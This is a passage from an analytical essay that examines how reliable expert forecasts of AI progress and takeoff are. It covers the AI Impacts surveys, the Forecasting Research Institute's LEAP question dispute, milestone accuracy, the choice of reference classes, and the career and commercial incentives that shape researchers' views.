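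This supports the earlier date less than it appears to. The projection estimates when a respondent's own area will reach human level, while HLMI arrives only when the slowest task reaches that level. Some areas, such as reinforcement learning, are methods that may never reach human level even if another method does. However, 60 per cent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17 per cent said it had been slower, so assuming a constant pace probably gives too late a date. The published formula also divides the years worked by the fraction of progress made, which gives the total time from when the person started until the area reaches human level. Unless the researchers then subtracted the years already worked, the time remaining is shorter still.

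### Contradictions within one person's answers

No respondent gave both an HLMI date and a FAOL date, so these conflicts are between groups. But each person who forecast a milestone gave three pairs of years and probabilities, which can contradict one another. Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers (about 3 per cent) from 206 people (about 7 per cent) because the answers rated a milestone less likely to have been reached by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Most researchers passed this very easy test, but removing the failures makes the published forecasts look slightly more coherent than the raw ones.

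The median answers about human extinction are inconsistent. The median chance that future AI advances cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 per cent, but it was 10 per cent when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI systems. The second outcome is included in the first, so it cannot be more likely. Both medians are small round numbers, so respondents may have done little more than choose between two familiar answers, but people with worked-out estimates would not have produced this inconsistency.

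Answers can vary far more than this. Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that members of the public put the chance of extinction from AI nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed this only once, and that AI researchers who had thought more about the subject gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other AI researchers. The result may not apply to experts, but nobody could have discovered it from a survey that used only one wording.

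### The dispute over the Forecasting Research Institute's question

Each group in the AI Impacts surveys was at least asked a clear question. A different problem arose in 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The institute gave panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) then reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of the rapid scenario. People could easily cite this figure as expert opinion on takeoff, but the scenario concerns how far AI will have come by 2030, not how fast it will improve after reaching human level.

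Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the panellists had forecast how other experts would vote rather than given that probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) shows that the question was what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching" the general level of progress.

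The blogger titotal, who had criticised the *AI 2027* forecast, distinguishes three quantities in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*: the chance that progress is rapid, the chance that "rapid" is the panel's most common answer, and the share of the panel that chooses it. The institute that ran the survey asked for the share, but described it in a footnote as a chance that the panel would choose "rapid" and reported it in the main text as the chance of rapid progress.

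A simple case shows how far apart these can be. Suppose an expert thinks that 90 per cent of the panel will say "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20 per cent will say so if it is not. If the expert gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance, the expected share is

0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36 per cent

Running the same calculation backwards shows how little we can learn from the published figure about an expert's own estimate. An expert with this view of the panel who expects a share of 23 per cent must think the chance of rapid progress is only about 4 per cent. If the expert thinks just 10 per cent of the panel would wrongly say "rapid", that chance rises to about 16 per cent. It reaches the published 23 per cent if the expert is certain that the panel will be unanimous and right.

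Few panellists probably did this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what the percentages referred to. One of the forecasters, David Mathers, admitted misreading the question. Many others may have given their own probability of rapid progress instead, though nobody can tell how many. For those who did, the original report was accidentally close to what they meant.

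Bouchard also objected that "slow" covers every outcome below the slow scenario, because that scenario is still the closest match. Bouchard's other objection was that the slow scenario describes quite capable machines, including household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, which might lead panellists to expect more progress than they otherwise would. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that the instructions allowed for different abilities to progress at different speeds and told panellists to choose the scenario that fitted best overall. These instructions deal with uneven progress, but the descriptions may still have influenced the answers, and only a second version of the question could measure that effect.

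The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid". It also defended the question to titotal, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so only a forecast of the panel's vote, not a direct forecast, could be scored. It added that the panel's collective judgement is more trustworthy than one member's, and that the mistake did not affect the report's main findings.

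Scoring forecasts is worthwhile, but a survey can do that and still ask experts directly what they believe. titotal suggested asking for each expert's own probability first, and then for a forecast of how the panel would vote. Both answers together would show whether an expert who expects few votes for "rapid" doubts rapid progress or thinks the panel underestimates its likelihood. Asking both questions would also have caught the confusion early, because identical answers from many people would have been a warning.

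### What inconsistency says about the answers

A change of wording moved the 50 per cent date from 17 years away to 34, so most respondents probably did not have a date in mind before they read the question. They seem to have made up an answer on the spot from a vague impression and whatever the question suggested. Their answers still carry some information. Someone who thinks HLMI is "a few decades away" might say either 17 or 34 years, and neither wording produced an average answer of three years or three centuries. But since wording alone can shift the answer by 17 years, a difference of ten years between two surveys with different wording means almost nothing.

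The average could still be right. If HLMI takes 25 years, the answers to the two wordings will have been wrong in opposite directions, and their average will have been nearly right. Averages of many poor guesses can be accurate when the errors are unrelated, because guesses that are too high offset those that are too low. But a framing effect shifts a whole group's answers in one direction, so adding respondents to that group does not remove it. Averaging over several wordings helps only if they produce errors in different directions, which a reader can't establish without forecasts whose outcomes are known.

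Consistent answers would not prove that the average answer is right. Researchers who all relied on the same mistaken assumption could give compatible answers to every version of a question. The check can therefore lower a reader's trust in an answer much more than raise it.

The AI Impacts answers about takeoff agree with one another fairly well. Differences in the periods and definitions used explain most of the variation, and no version of the question has a median close to 0% or 100%. This supports the claim that many researchers consider a rapid speed-up after HLMI a real possibility. It doesn't support a precise probability, particularly since the survey designers never varied a takeoff question the way they varied the HLMI question. Grace herself calls the experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable". She recommends treating them as rough estimates and as a reason to do more dedicated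 analysis, rather than acting on the exact numbers.

The AAAI panel gave only one answer, "overall skepticism", in one form of words, so there is no second answer to check it against. That is not a reason to trust it more than the AI Impacts surveys, whose conflicts are visible because Grace and her colleagues looked for them and published what they found. If someone had asked the twenty-five panellists in 2009 for the chance of an explosion within five years of human-level AI, and then for the number of years until an explosion became as likely as not, their answers might have been just as far apart.

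## How often expert judgements are snap ones, and how often they prove right

In 2009 Yudkowsky gave AI researchers' verdict on takeoff little weight because he assumed that most of them had made snap judgements. Hanson gave it more weight because he thought contrarians are usually wrong. Yudkowsky was relying on a base rate for how often expert opinions rest on little analysis, while Hanson was relying on one for how often expert opinions turn out to be correct.

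An outsider can't work out how often expert judgements are right from how often they are snap ones, or the reverse, because a quick guess can be right and a long analysis wrong. The more important figure is how much more often analysed opinions are right than snap ones. If snap judgements are right 70 per cent of the time and analysed ones 75 per cent, learning which kind an opinion is should hardly affect how far anyone trusts it. If the figures are 50 and 90 per cent, it should matter a great deal. Nobody has measured this difference for opinions about takeoff, and the evidence on each base rate separately is patchy.

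### How much thought lies behind the answers

The direct evidence is thin, and most of it comes from one survey. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much thought they had given to when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 7.6 per cent said "a great deal" about the timing, and 10.3 per cent about the social impacts. The question on social impacts came with examples to explain the options: "very little" meant that respondents couldn't remember thinking about the subject, "a little" that it had come up in conversation a few times, "a lot" that they had thought enough to have views of their own, and "a great deal" that it had been a particular interest.

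Some people who chose "a lot" may have done real analysis, so we can't call nine-tenths of the answers snap judgements. The questions also didn't mention takeoff. A researcher could have thought for years about AI and jobs without ever asking whether one improvement in software makes the next easier to find. The sample may be skewed too. Grace thinks people who work on AI safety were probably keener to take part, which would raise the share of respondents who had thought hard. But people in industry, some of whom may have watched AI take over parts of their own research, were only 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

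Grace and colleagues estimate that the median respondent finished in 16 minutes. Those asked about full automation of labour had to give thirty numbers, three for each of four tasks, five occupations and full automation itself. If they had spent all 16 minutes on these, they would have had about half a minute per number, and they had other questions to answer. This group may have taken longer than the median, but hardly long enough to work anything out.

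An expert may answer quickly because they thought about the question earlier, so a fast answer isn't necessarily a snap judgement. Times for each question would help a little, especially alongside the reports of earlier thought. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* includes a timer on the consent page, so the software could record how long people spent on a page, but the published results include no times for the takeoff questions.

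People who had thought more answered slightly differently on some subjects. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median probability of 9 per cent to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, compared with 5 per cent among those who had thought little. On the overall effect of HLMI, both groups gave a median of 5 per cent to an extremely bad outcome, but those who had thought more gave 15 per cent to an extremely good one, compared with 10 per cent among the others. Even these small differences are hard to interpret, since people who were already worried about a subject may have thought more about it for that reason.

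One table in the paper may contain an error. In it, 71 per cent of those who had thought more put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent. That can't be true if the group's median was 5 per cent, the figure in the next table.

Grace and colleagues do not report whether people who had thought a great deal about the subject answered the takeoff questions differently from the rest. Their anonymised data are public, so someone could make the comparison, but it would be weak. About 300 people answered each takeoff question, so if a tenth of them had thought a great deal about the subject, that group would have only about thirty people.

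There are also indirect signs that these forecasts are snap judgements. If researchers had worked out their dates from what they knew about AI, experience should make some difference, but neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI. Where they had studied as undergraduates did have a significant effect. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) records a far larger gap, with Asian graduates expecting it in 30 years and North American ones in 74. The gap seems more likely to come from an outlook people absorbed from those around them than from any differences in what the two groups work on.

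Researchers also seem not to know how much they disagree. In 2016 their estimates of when HLMI would arrive varied enormously, yet more than half thought their views on the question differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's. By 2023 that share was 44 per cent. If they had discussed the question thoroughly with colleagues, they would presumably have noticed the disagreement.

The milestone forecasts are stronger evidence of snap judgement. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts asked experts when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker. For most tasks, the median answer was exactly five or ten years.

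| Median time until an even chance of success | Tasks in 2016 | Tasks in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly five years | 4 | 16 |
| Exactly ten years | 15 | 6 |
| Anything else | 13 | 10 |

An estimate of "ten years" looks like a way of saying that a thing is hard but will happen. It would be a strange coincidence if translating speech from subtitled films, assembling Lego and writing a Top 40 song were all ten years off. Round numbers alone are weak evidence of snap judgement, though, because careful people also round their estimates.

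This evidence supports Yudkowsky's expectation that snap judgements are common among AI researchers in general, but that expectation applies less well to the AAAI panel. The panel's members talked for months, split into subgroups and reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion, which is much more than a survey respondent does in 15 minutes. How much of that time they spent on takeoff is unknown. A reader who starts from the survey figures should therefore raise the estimate for the panel somewhat, but not close to certainty.

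### How the milestone forecasts fared

The forecasts for the 32 tasks can also be checked for accuracy. The writer Scott Alexander graded both rounds in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023, two years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*. He found the accuracy of the 2016 round "mind-boggling". He counted six milestones that AI had reached before the median date and six that were late, including tasks AI had still not managed. On that count, the 352 researchers showed no bias towards early or late dates. They had also correctly picked 2023 as the year AI would write good high school history essays.

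The record is less impressive on a closer look. The dates in Alexander's own table give eight late milestones, not six. AI had reached three of these after the median date, one only half a year late, and had not reached the other five. The difference is minor, but the essay forecast has a bigger problem. Each researcher saw four of the 32 tasks, in one of two wordings, and Alexander graded only the wording that asked for years, which happened to do well. Only about 22 people can have produced its date of 2023. A similar number answered the other wording, and they gave AI a 25 per cent chance of writing such essays within ten years and a 50 per cent chance within twenty, which puts the even-odds date at 2036.

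Alexander also reports that only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range between the researchers' 10 per cent and 90 per cent dates. But by 2023 only three of the 32 milestones, including Angry Birds, had reached their 90 per cent date, so no others could yet have missed the range by being late. Another nine unmet milestones had a median date of 2026, so his score for the 2016 round was early.

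The 2022 round scored much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of its milestones by 2023, all before the median forecast. But the earliest median date on the list was 2024, so any milestone reached by 2023 was bound to be early.

The early arrival of these milestones does count against the 2022 respondents. Eight of the nine came before the date by which respondents had given them even a 10 per cent chance. If those dates had been well judged, no more than about three of the 32 tasks should have come so soon. Three of the nine had been reached before the survey began. For example, a poker program had beaten a World Series champion in 2019, yet the median forecast in 2022 for winning the World Series was 2027. ChatGPT, released a few months after the survey closed, reached five more that respondents had put four to ten years away.

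The survey's wording makes these answers look even worse. AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of deciding to try. By that standard, the ChatGPT milestones were almost certainly already feasible when people were answering the survey.

Most of the nine misses, however, come from a single mistake, which was failing to see how capable language models had become. Alexander's grading also isn't entirely consistent. He marks transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from a video as achieved when grading the 2016 forecasts, but as not achieved when grading the 2022 ones.

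Alexander explains the contrast between the rounds by saying that respondents were expressing an attitude. If "six years" is how a researcher says that a problem is hard but not hopeless, the answer will be six years whenever anyone asks. For something that happens in 2023, that answer looks accurate if given in 2016 but is far off if given in 2022. Fixed answers of this kind would have moved the forecast dates six years later over the six years between the surveys, and the median milestone moved three years later. Grace and colleagues made a similar comparison for 18 tasks between 2016 and their later surveys and found that 15 forecasts had moved later.

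The order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to master the tasks was weakly correlated with the actual order, at between 0.1 and 0.2 by Alexander's estimate. The forecasts were better than nothing, but they would have been very little help to someone who wanted to know what AI would do next.

### Forecasts by other experts and crowds

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years from the date of the prediction. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. Most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so this is mainly evidence that the predictors lacked a reliable method, and only partly a measure of their accuracy.

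People who forecast regularly have a better record in general, though a weaker one on AI. Metaculus is a website where thousands of people forecast events and receive scores. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts easily beat Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that estimates the chance of an event only from how often it has happened so far. The margin was 1.25 points over all questions and 0.88 on those about AI, which is 70 per cent as large, though Alexander calls it about half. The AI questions may have been harder.

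The same crowd's forecasts of when general AI will arrive have been erratic. Its date for one easier version of the question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after the release of the language model GPT-3, rose again, and then dropped sharply in April 2022. Several forecasters attributed the last drop to a Google paper, though one of them admitted that it confirmed a trend they already thought likely. News that only confirms what people expect should not move their forecast by many years.

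The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored its 2022 tournament between subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. By 2025, neither group was clearly more accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI. On four questions, three about benchmarks and one about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. AI researchers in 2016 had expected AI to take until 2051 to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students.

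The institute's newer expert panel, which answered the disputed question about slow and rapid progress, also seems to have underestimated AI. Its median forecast for 2026 was that AI would solve 14 per cent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 per cent. The forecast and the score may refer to different sets of problems, so the size of the error is uncertain.

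From 2022 onwards, experts mostly erred by expecting too little of AI in the near term. Alexander warns against corrections such as moving every expert forecast earlier, because people tend to see the bias that suits them, and many forecasters have already tried to correct for their own biases. His warning applies more strongly to long-range dates than to next year's benchmark scores, where repeated misses in the same direction are a fair reason to adjust.

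### Forecasters who publish a model

Yudkowsky's preference for worked-out analysis would be easier to support if people who build explicit models had forecast better. The best-known early model is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when someone would be willing to pay for it. Her median date for transformative AI, which Alexander describes as AI that can do everything as well as people can, was 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040 because language models had impressed her, she had lowered the bar for "transformative", and she had corrected inputs such as the price of computing.

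Alexander had hoped that building a model would keep a forecaster's estimates from swinging with the news, and he was disappointed. His complaint is fair, but Cotra could at least say which inputs had changed, which a survey respondent whose answer moves by twelve years usually can't do.

Models agree with one another no better than intuitions do. Grace and colleagues list several models, with median dates of 2052, 2064, later than 2100 and, for one based on how often new insights arrive, later than 3000. The forecasts they class as judgements range only from 2031 to 2060, leaving out the survey question about full automation of labour. A claim that "the modellers" did well is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which ones.

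The AI Futures Project has graded the forecasts it made in *AI 2027*. It estimated that AI advanced in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario, and later raised that figure to about 75 per cent. At those rates, a year of progress in the scenario takes about sixteen to eighteen months. The group therefore overestimated progress, unlike the experts in the tournament and on the panel, who underestimated it.

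The comparison isn't a fair test of whether the modellers came closer than the experts. The AI Futures Project published in April 2025 and graded its predictions for the rest of that year, whereas the tournament's experts were looking up to three years ahead and the respondents of 2016 seven years or more. The group also chose which predictions to make and graded them itself. The pace of progress relative to a scenario is also a different quantity from a score on a benchmark. Selection affects the comparison too, because people remember *AI 2027* for being vivid and roughly on course, while hardly anyone goes back to grade the model that gave 3000.

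In a fair test, both groups would answer the same questions on the same day, and someone else would score the answers. The forecasters would also have to record beforehand whether they had built a model, looked up a trend or gone with their first impression. The Forecasting Research Institute could easily add that question about method to its existing panel. Until then, the track records neither support nor refute the claim that explicit analysis makes AI forecasts more accurate.

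### Why none of this scores a takeoff forecast

No intelligence explosion has happened, and nothing has ruled one out. The AI Impacts questions about takeoff cover periods of two and thirty years after HLMI arrives, so nobody will be able to score the forecasts until those periods end. The AAAI panel gave no date or starting point.

The judgement of "overall skepticism" also gave no probability, so it couldn't be scored properly even if an intelligence explosion occurred. Forecasters often measure error as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. "Overall skepticism" might mean a 1 per cent chance or a 30 per cent chance. If an explosion occurred, the first forecast would have an error of 0.98 and the second 0.49.

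The milestone records bear on takeoff only indirectly, because they concern how soon AI would reach certain abilities while people were doing most of the research. Takeoff speed depends on what happens afterwards, particularly on whether r stays above 1 with a fixed stock of computers. A researcher who wrongly put poker in 2027, or one who predicted ChatGPT to the month, could be right or wrong about whether each improvement in software will be harder to find than the last.

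Still, the misses are some evidence, because a person who didn't know what AI could already do in 2022 had probably not been following the trends that a takeoff forecast needs. This could bias the forecast in either direction. A forecaster who underestimated how fast software improves would expect too slow a takeoff. But if recent gains came mostly from larger computers, a forecaster who learned about the gains and credited them to researchers would overestimate r.

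A good record at building AI probably would not help either. The lack of any link between citations and dates suggests that eminence in the field adds little on this question. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, argues that forecasting is a different activity from building the most advanced systems. He compares relying on AI researchers alone to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers know part of the answer, but the rest lies in economics, history and the study of forecasting, and no profession covers all of it. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned reports to fill that gap, so he had some stake in the conclusion. But it is hard to dispute, since nobody has professional experience of observing AI takeoffs.

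### Which earlier cases to compare with

When people can't check a judgement directly, they ask how often similar judgements have been right. The answer depends heavily on which set of similar cases, or reference class, they choose. The panel's scepticism belongs to several reference classes: rejections of contrarian claims, dismissals of possible new technologies, and forecasts about AI.

Hanson used contrarian claims as his reference class, and if 95 per cent of those are false, the panel was very probably right. It's hard to see how anyone could count such claims without deciding whether perpetual motion machines and plate tectonics belong on the same list. Which claims count as contrarian also changes with fashion. An intelligence explosion was a contrarian idea in 2009, but 53 per cent of the researchers who judged the argument for one in 2023 gave the argument at least an even chance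 of being correct. A reader who relied on this class would have had to raise the probability of an intelligence explosion as the idea became respectable, even if nobody had learned anything new about takeoff.

Critics of the panel prefer to compare it with experts who dismissed new technology, and they can produce a long list of embarrassing quotations about aircraft, telephones and computers. Like Yudkowsky's story about Kelvin, such lists leave out the dismissals that proved right, so they are almost no evidence of how often experts are wrong. A list of fifty mistaken dismissals could come from a thousand dismissals, of which 95 per cent were right, or from a hundred, of which only half were.

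Sceptics have their own list of researchers who promised, in the early decades of AI, that thinking machines would arrive within a generation. It has the same defect, because it leaves out the cautious predictions of those years, which are not famous. Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy study which found that hype about AI seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how much hype there was even then.

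Forecasts about AI seem the most natural reference class. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) cites an AI Impacts count, as of 2018, of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, of varying quality. But the conclusion a reader draws from such forecasts depends on the period. The bold promises of the 1960s would lead a reader to conclude that people expect too much of AI, and the forecasts of 2022 that they expect too little.

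A calculation with Laplace's rule shows how large the effect of such choices can be. In one form, the rule says that after n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

In 2021, when AI research was 65 years old, this method gave human-level AI a 15/81, or 19 per cent, chance of arriving by 2036. But Karnofsky points out that AI models had come close to the size of an insect's brain only in the preceding decade or so. If only those ten years count as serious attempts, the chance becomes 15/26, or 58 per cent. A more careful Open Philanthropy report, which also considered the number of researchers and the computing power they used, put the chance at 8 per cent. All three figures are based on the same history of AI, in which nobody had yet succeeded.

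If a trial of takeoff means a period in which AI does nearly all the research, there have been no trials, so n is 0 and the rule gives a 1/2 chance of an explosion at the first trial. It gives the same chance for anything that nobody has ever tried.

The history of economic growth is another candidate, and a closer one, because it concerns how fast change can accelerate. Karnofsky cites one projection from the long-run record in which the world economy would be growing by more than 30 per cent a year at some point between 2043 and 2065. But someone who used only the past century of fairly steady growth in rich countries would project more of the same. The result depends on the starting date, much as it depended on the choice of curve in *AI 2027*.

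No way of choosing a reference class is neutral, but some choices are easier to defend than others. A useful class includes successes as well as failures, and was drawn up before the outcomes were known. The AI Impacts milestones meet both conditions, but famous quotations and most talk of contrarians do not. The cases in the class should also resemble the present one in whatever makes such judgements right or wrong. The milestones are the best available record of expert forecasts about AI, but they are a poor match for takeoff because they were clearly defined and came due within years, which made them easier to forecast.

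## What researchers gain or lose by taking the question seriously

Since nobody can check a takeoff forecast against the outcome yet, people on both sides judge the forecasters by their motives. Yudkowsky accused academics of having a status incentive to dismiss silly-sounding ideas, and his own institute depended on donors who took one such idea seriously. Even if nobody lies, motives like these can shape what a whole profession appears to believe.

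### From an incentive to a verdict

Incentives first affect what people study. A young researcher may think an intelligence explosion has a one-in-five chance and still choose a different thesis topic because examiners and grant committees know how to judge it. Nobody then collects the evidence that might have changed colleagues' minds. People who are sure the idea is nonsense also avoid it, so bad arguments for it go unanswered.

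Incentives also affect who joins a panel. Organisers want eminent members, and researchers mostly become eminent by working on topics their profession already values. A panel chosen for eminence will therefore have few members who have spent years on an unfashionable question. A panel chosen by a charity that campaigns on AI risk would probably have too many of them.

Members then decide what to say aloud. Suppose ten of twenty-five panellists think an explosion is quite likely, but five of them keep quiet because they fear looking foolish to people who may later judge their grant applications. The chairs hear fifteen sceptics and five believers, so they can honestly report "overall skepticism" even though two-fifths of the panel disagree.

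A joint report leaves out still more, because every member has to accept the wording, and people who disagree about a probability can usually agree on a sentence that doesn't give one. There is no evidence that any of this happened on the AAAI panel, but its published verdict would look the same if it had.

At a company whose leaders often talk about AI that improves itself, an employee who doubts the idea also has reasons to keep quiet.

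### Interviews in companies and universities

The best direct evidence on these pressures is Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven of the 25 through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement (AI that designs better AI), eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and through contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

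Seven participants worked at frontier companies, the ones with the most capable language models, and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, five of them PhD students. The remaining five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

Nearly all the experts accepted that AI might one day improve itself, but they disagreed about how soon and how explosively. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth.

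Company researchers and academics also described different workplaces. All the company researchers reported regularly discussing self-improving AI with colleagues, and one was impressed that the company's leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics had often given the subject little thought. One PhD student said that anyone who raised it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise an idea seem to know too little about it.

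The evidence on funding is weaker. The remark that academics would "lose funding or something" if they discussed the subject came from a company researcher, not from an academic who had lost a grant. None of the fourteen core questions covered what participants had lost, or feared losing, by taking the subject seriously. The interviews therefore show that some researchers expect ridicule, but not how often careers have suffered.

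Field and colleagues acknowledge their sample was not random. Of the people they invited, 157 did not take part, and someone who finds the subject embarrassing is unlikely to spend an hour discussing it. Academics who had published on self-improving AI had already publicly associated themselves with the idea. Both facts suggest the interviews understate the discomfort in universities. But recruiting through safety researchers' contacts probably brought in people who were more worried than most. Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and that share may be much lower among AI researchers in general.

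Field alone developed the themes and labelled the transcripts, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have labelled them the same way. The team had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sort participants into categories for the charts. The paper is also inconsistent about how many participants deny that AI could improve itself, with one in one passage and two in another.

The researchers had a stake in the subject. MATS paid for the work, and Krueger founded a non-profit called Evitable. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes him calling it "insane" to hand self-improvement over to a system that isn't clearly aligned, meaning one that may not do what its makers intend. This doesn't make the quotations less genuine, but it might have affected which ones the researchers chose to print.

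Incentives are only one possible cause of the split. A former company researcher attributed it to people inside the companies having watched progress at first hand and remembering old objections that turned out to be false. Other participants pointed out that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, in which case the difference existed before anyone changed jobs.

Former employees offer a rough test of whether the workplace shapes researchers' views, since they have the experience but no longer work among believers. The four in the sample had mixed views on whether the path to automated research was clear. That is slight evidence of workplace influence, but four people are too few to be conclusive, and some may have left because they had doubts. Asking the same researchers for their views before they join a company and again two years later would be more informative.

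### The cost of unfashionable work

Better evidence that unusual research is penalised comes from outside AI. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2016; final version in *Research Policy*, 2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan tracked fourteen years of citations to 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They counted an article as novel if its references paired journals that no earlier article had cited together, and as more novel the less those journals had in common. Only 11 per cent of articles made any new pairing, and those with scores in the top 1 per cent of their discipline counted as highly novel.

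Highly novel articles appeared in less prestigious journals, whose impact factors (a measure of how often other articles cite a journal) were 18 per cent lower than for comparable articles. They were less likely than other articles to be among the most cited 1 per cent in their discipline and year during their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Over fourteen years, their odds were 40 per cent higher. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to gain an advantage.

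Committees that award jobs and grants often look at citations over two or three years. A researcher on a three-year contract would therefore be applying for the next job while unusual work still looks worse than ordinary work. When recognition does come, it tends to come from other disciplines, while hiring committees mostly consist of people from the researcher's own. Work on takeoff draws on machine learning, economics and forecasting, so researchers who do it probably face this disadvantage.

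The results are weaker evidence about whether unfashionable ideas are right, because citations measure attention rather than truth, and an article can cite an unusual mix of journals while reaching a popular conclusion. Big hits are also rare. If an ordinary article has a 1 per cent chance of becoming one, 40 per cent higher odds raise that to about 1.4 per cent, so nearly all highly novel articles still fall short. The lower impact factors may partly reflect researchers choosing specialised journals, but the data cover only published articles, so they miss projects that researchers abandoned because they expected a poor reception.

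Hanson, who defended the AAAI panel against Yudkowsky in 2009, has himself argued that academic careers punish contrarians, even those who prove to be right. Reason's *Being Right Too Early Is Not a Good Career Move* quotes his argument at length. He imagines two people choosing between a standard and a contrarian view. The one who takes the standard view gains some favour with powerful people, which brings better contacts, publications and posts, while the contrarian becomes slightly suspect and loses such opportunities.

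Years later the contrarian view becomes respectable, and people with money and jobs to give want to support it. The contrarian published first and knows the subject better, but the cautious person has more prestige, knows the standard methods and can explain the new subject to a conventional audience. If the cautious person wins the first few contests for funding or posts, journals, students and reporters follow, and their lead grows. Hanson consoles contrarians that they may have more intellectual influence in the end, even if others get the credit.

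If Hanson is right, even researchers who are confident that a fast takeoff is likely have reason to wait for others to say so first. Their silence would then be poor evidence that they disagree. However, his evidence is a list of people he thinks something similar happened to, including the physicist Hugh Everett, the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart and himself. Counterexamples are easy to find. Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks for decades while most AI researchers thought them a dead end, and in 2024 he shared a Nobel Prize for that work.

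Some penalty is also reasonable. An economist who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right, and employers can fairly ignore that success. Public commentators often face the opposite incentive to academics, because a startling prediction that comes true can make their reputation, while people soon forget the ones that fail. A contrarian who depends on readers or donors, as Yudkowsky did, may gain from a view that would harm a university career.

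### Incentives to expect a fast takeoff

AI companies need investors to believe that progress will be fast. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the leading companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that managing investors' expectations is central to raising it. If AI will soon do the work of AI researchers, it may soon do most other office work, and a leading AI company could be extremely valuable.

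In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf believes that Amodei's worry is sincere but secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, for example by making rivals adopt testing and auditing practices it already follows.

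Anthropic has since made such a claim to investors. *Iron Makes Iron* (Ball, 2026) quotes the amended filing for its share sale, in which the company says it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Because investors can sue over misleading statements, a company has reason not to invent progress, but also to list every risk its lawyers can think of. The filing is better evidence than a speech, though the word "may" commits the company to very little.

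Employees of AI companies often receive part of their pay in shares, so they too gain when investors expect rapid progress. Warnings about losing control are less clearly in their interest, because they might lead governments to restrict the product but can also make it sound powerful. It would therefore be wrong to assume that company staff will always exaggerate the danger, or always play it down.

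Safety organisations have their own reasons to expect a fast takeoff. If takeoff turned out to be slow and easy to manage, donors would have less reason to support them and their staff would have spent years on a lesser problem. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale risks, condemned Anthropic for pursuing AI that can build itself. Its statement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, opens with the words "Experts agree", which overstates how much they agree. The researchers in the interviews disagreed about basic questions of timing, and those in the 2023 AI Impacts survey were split over the argument for an intelligence explosion.

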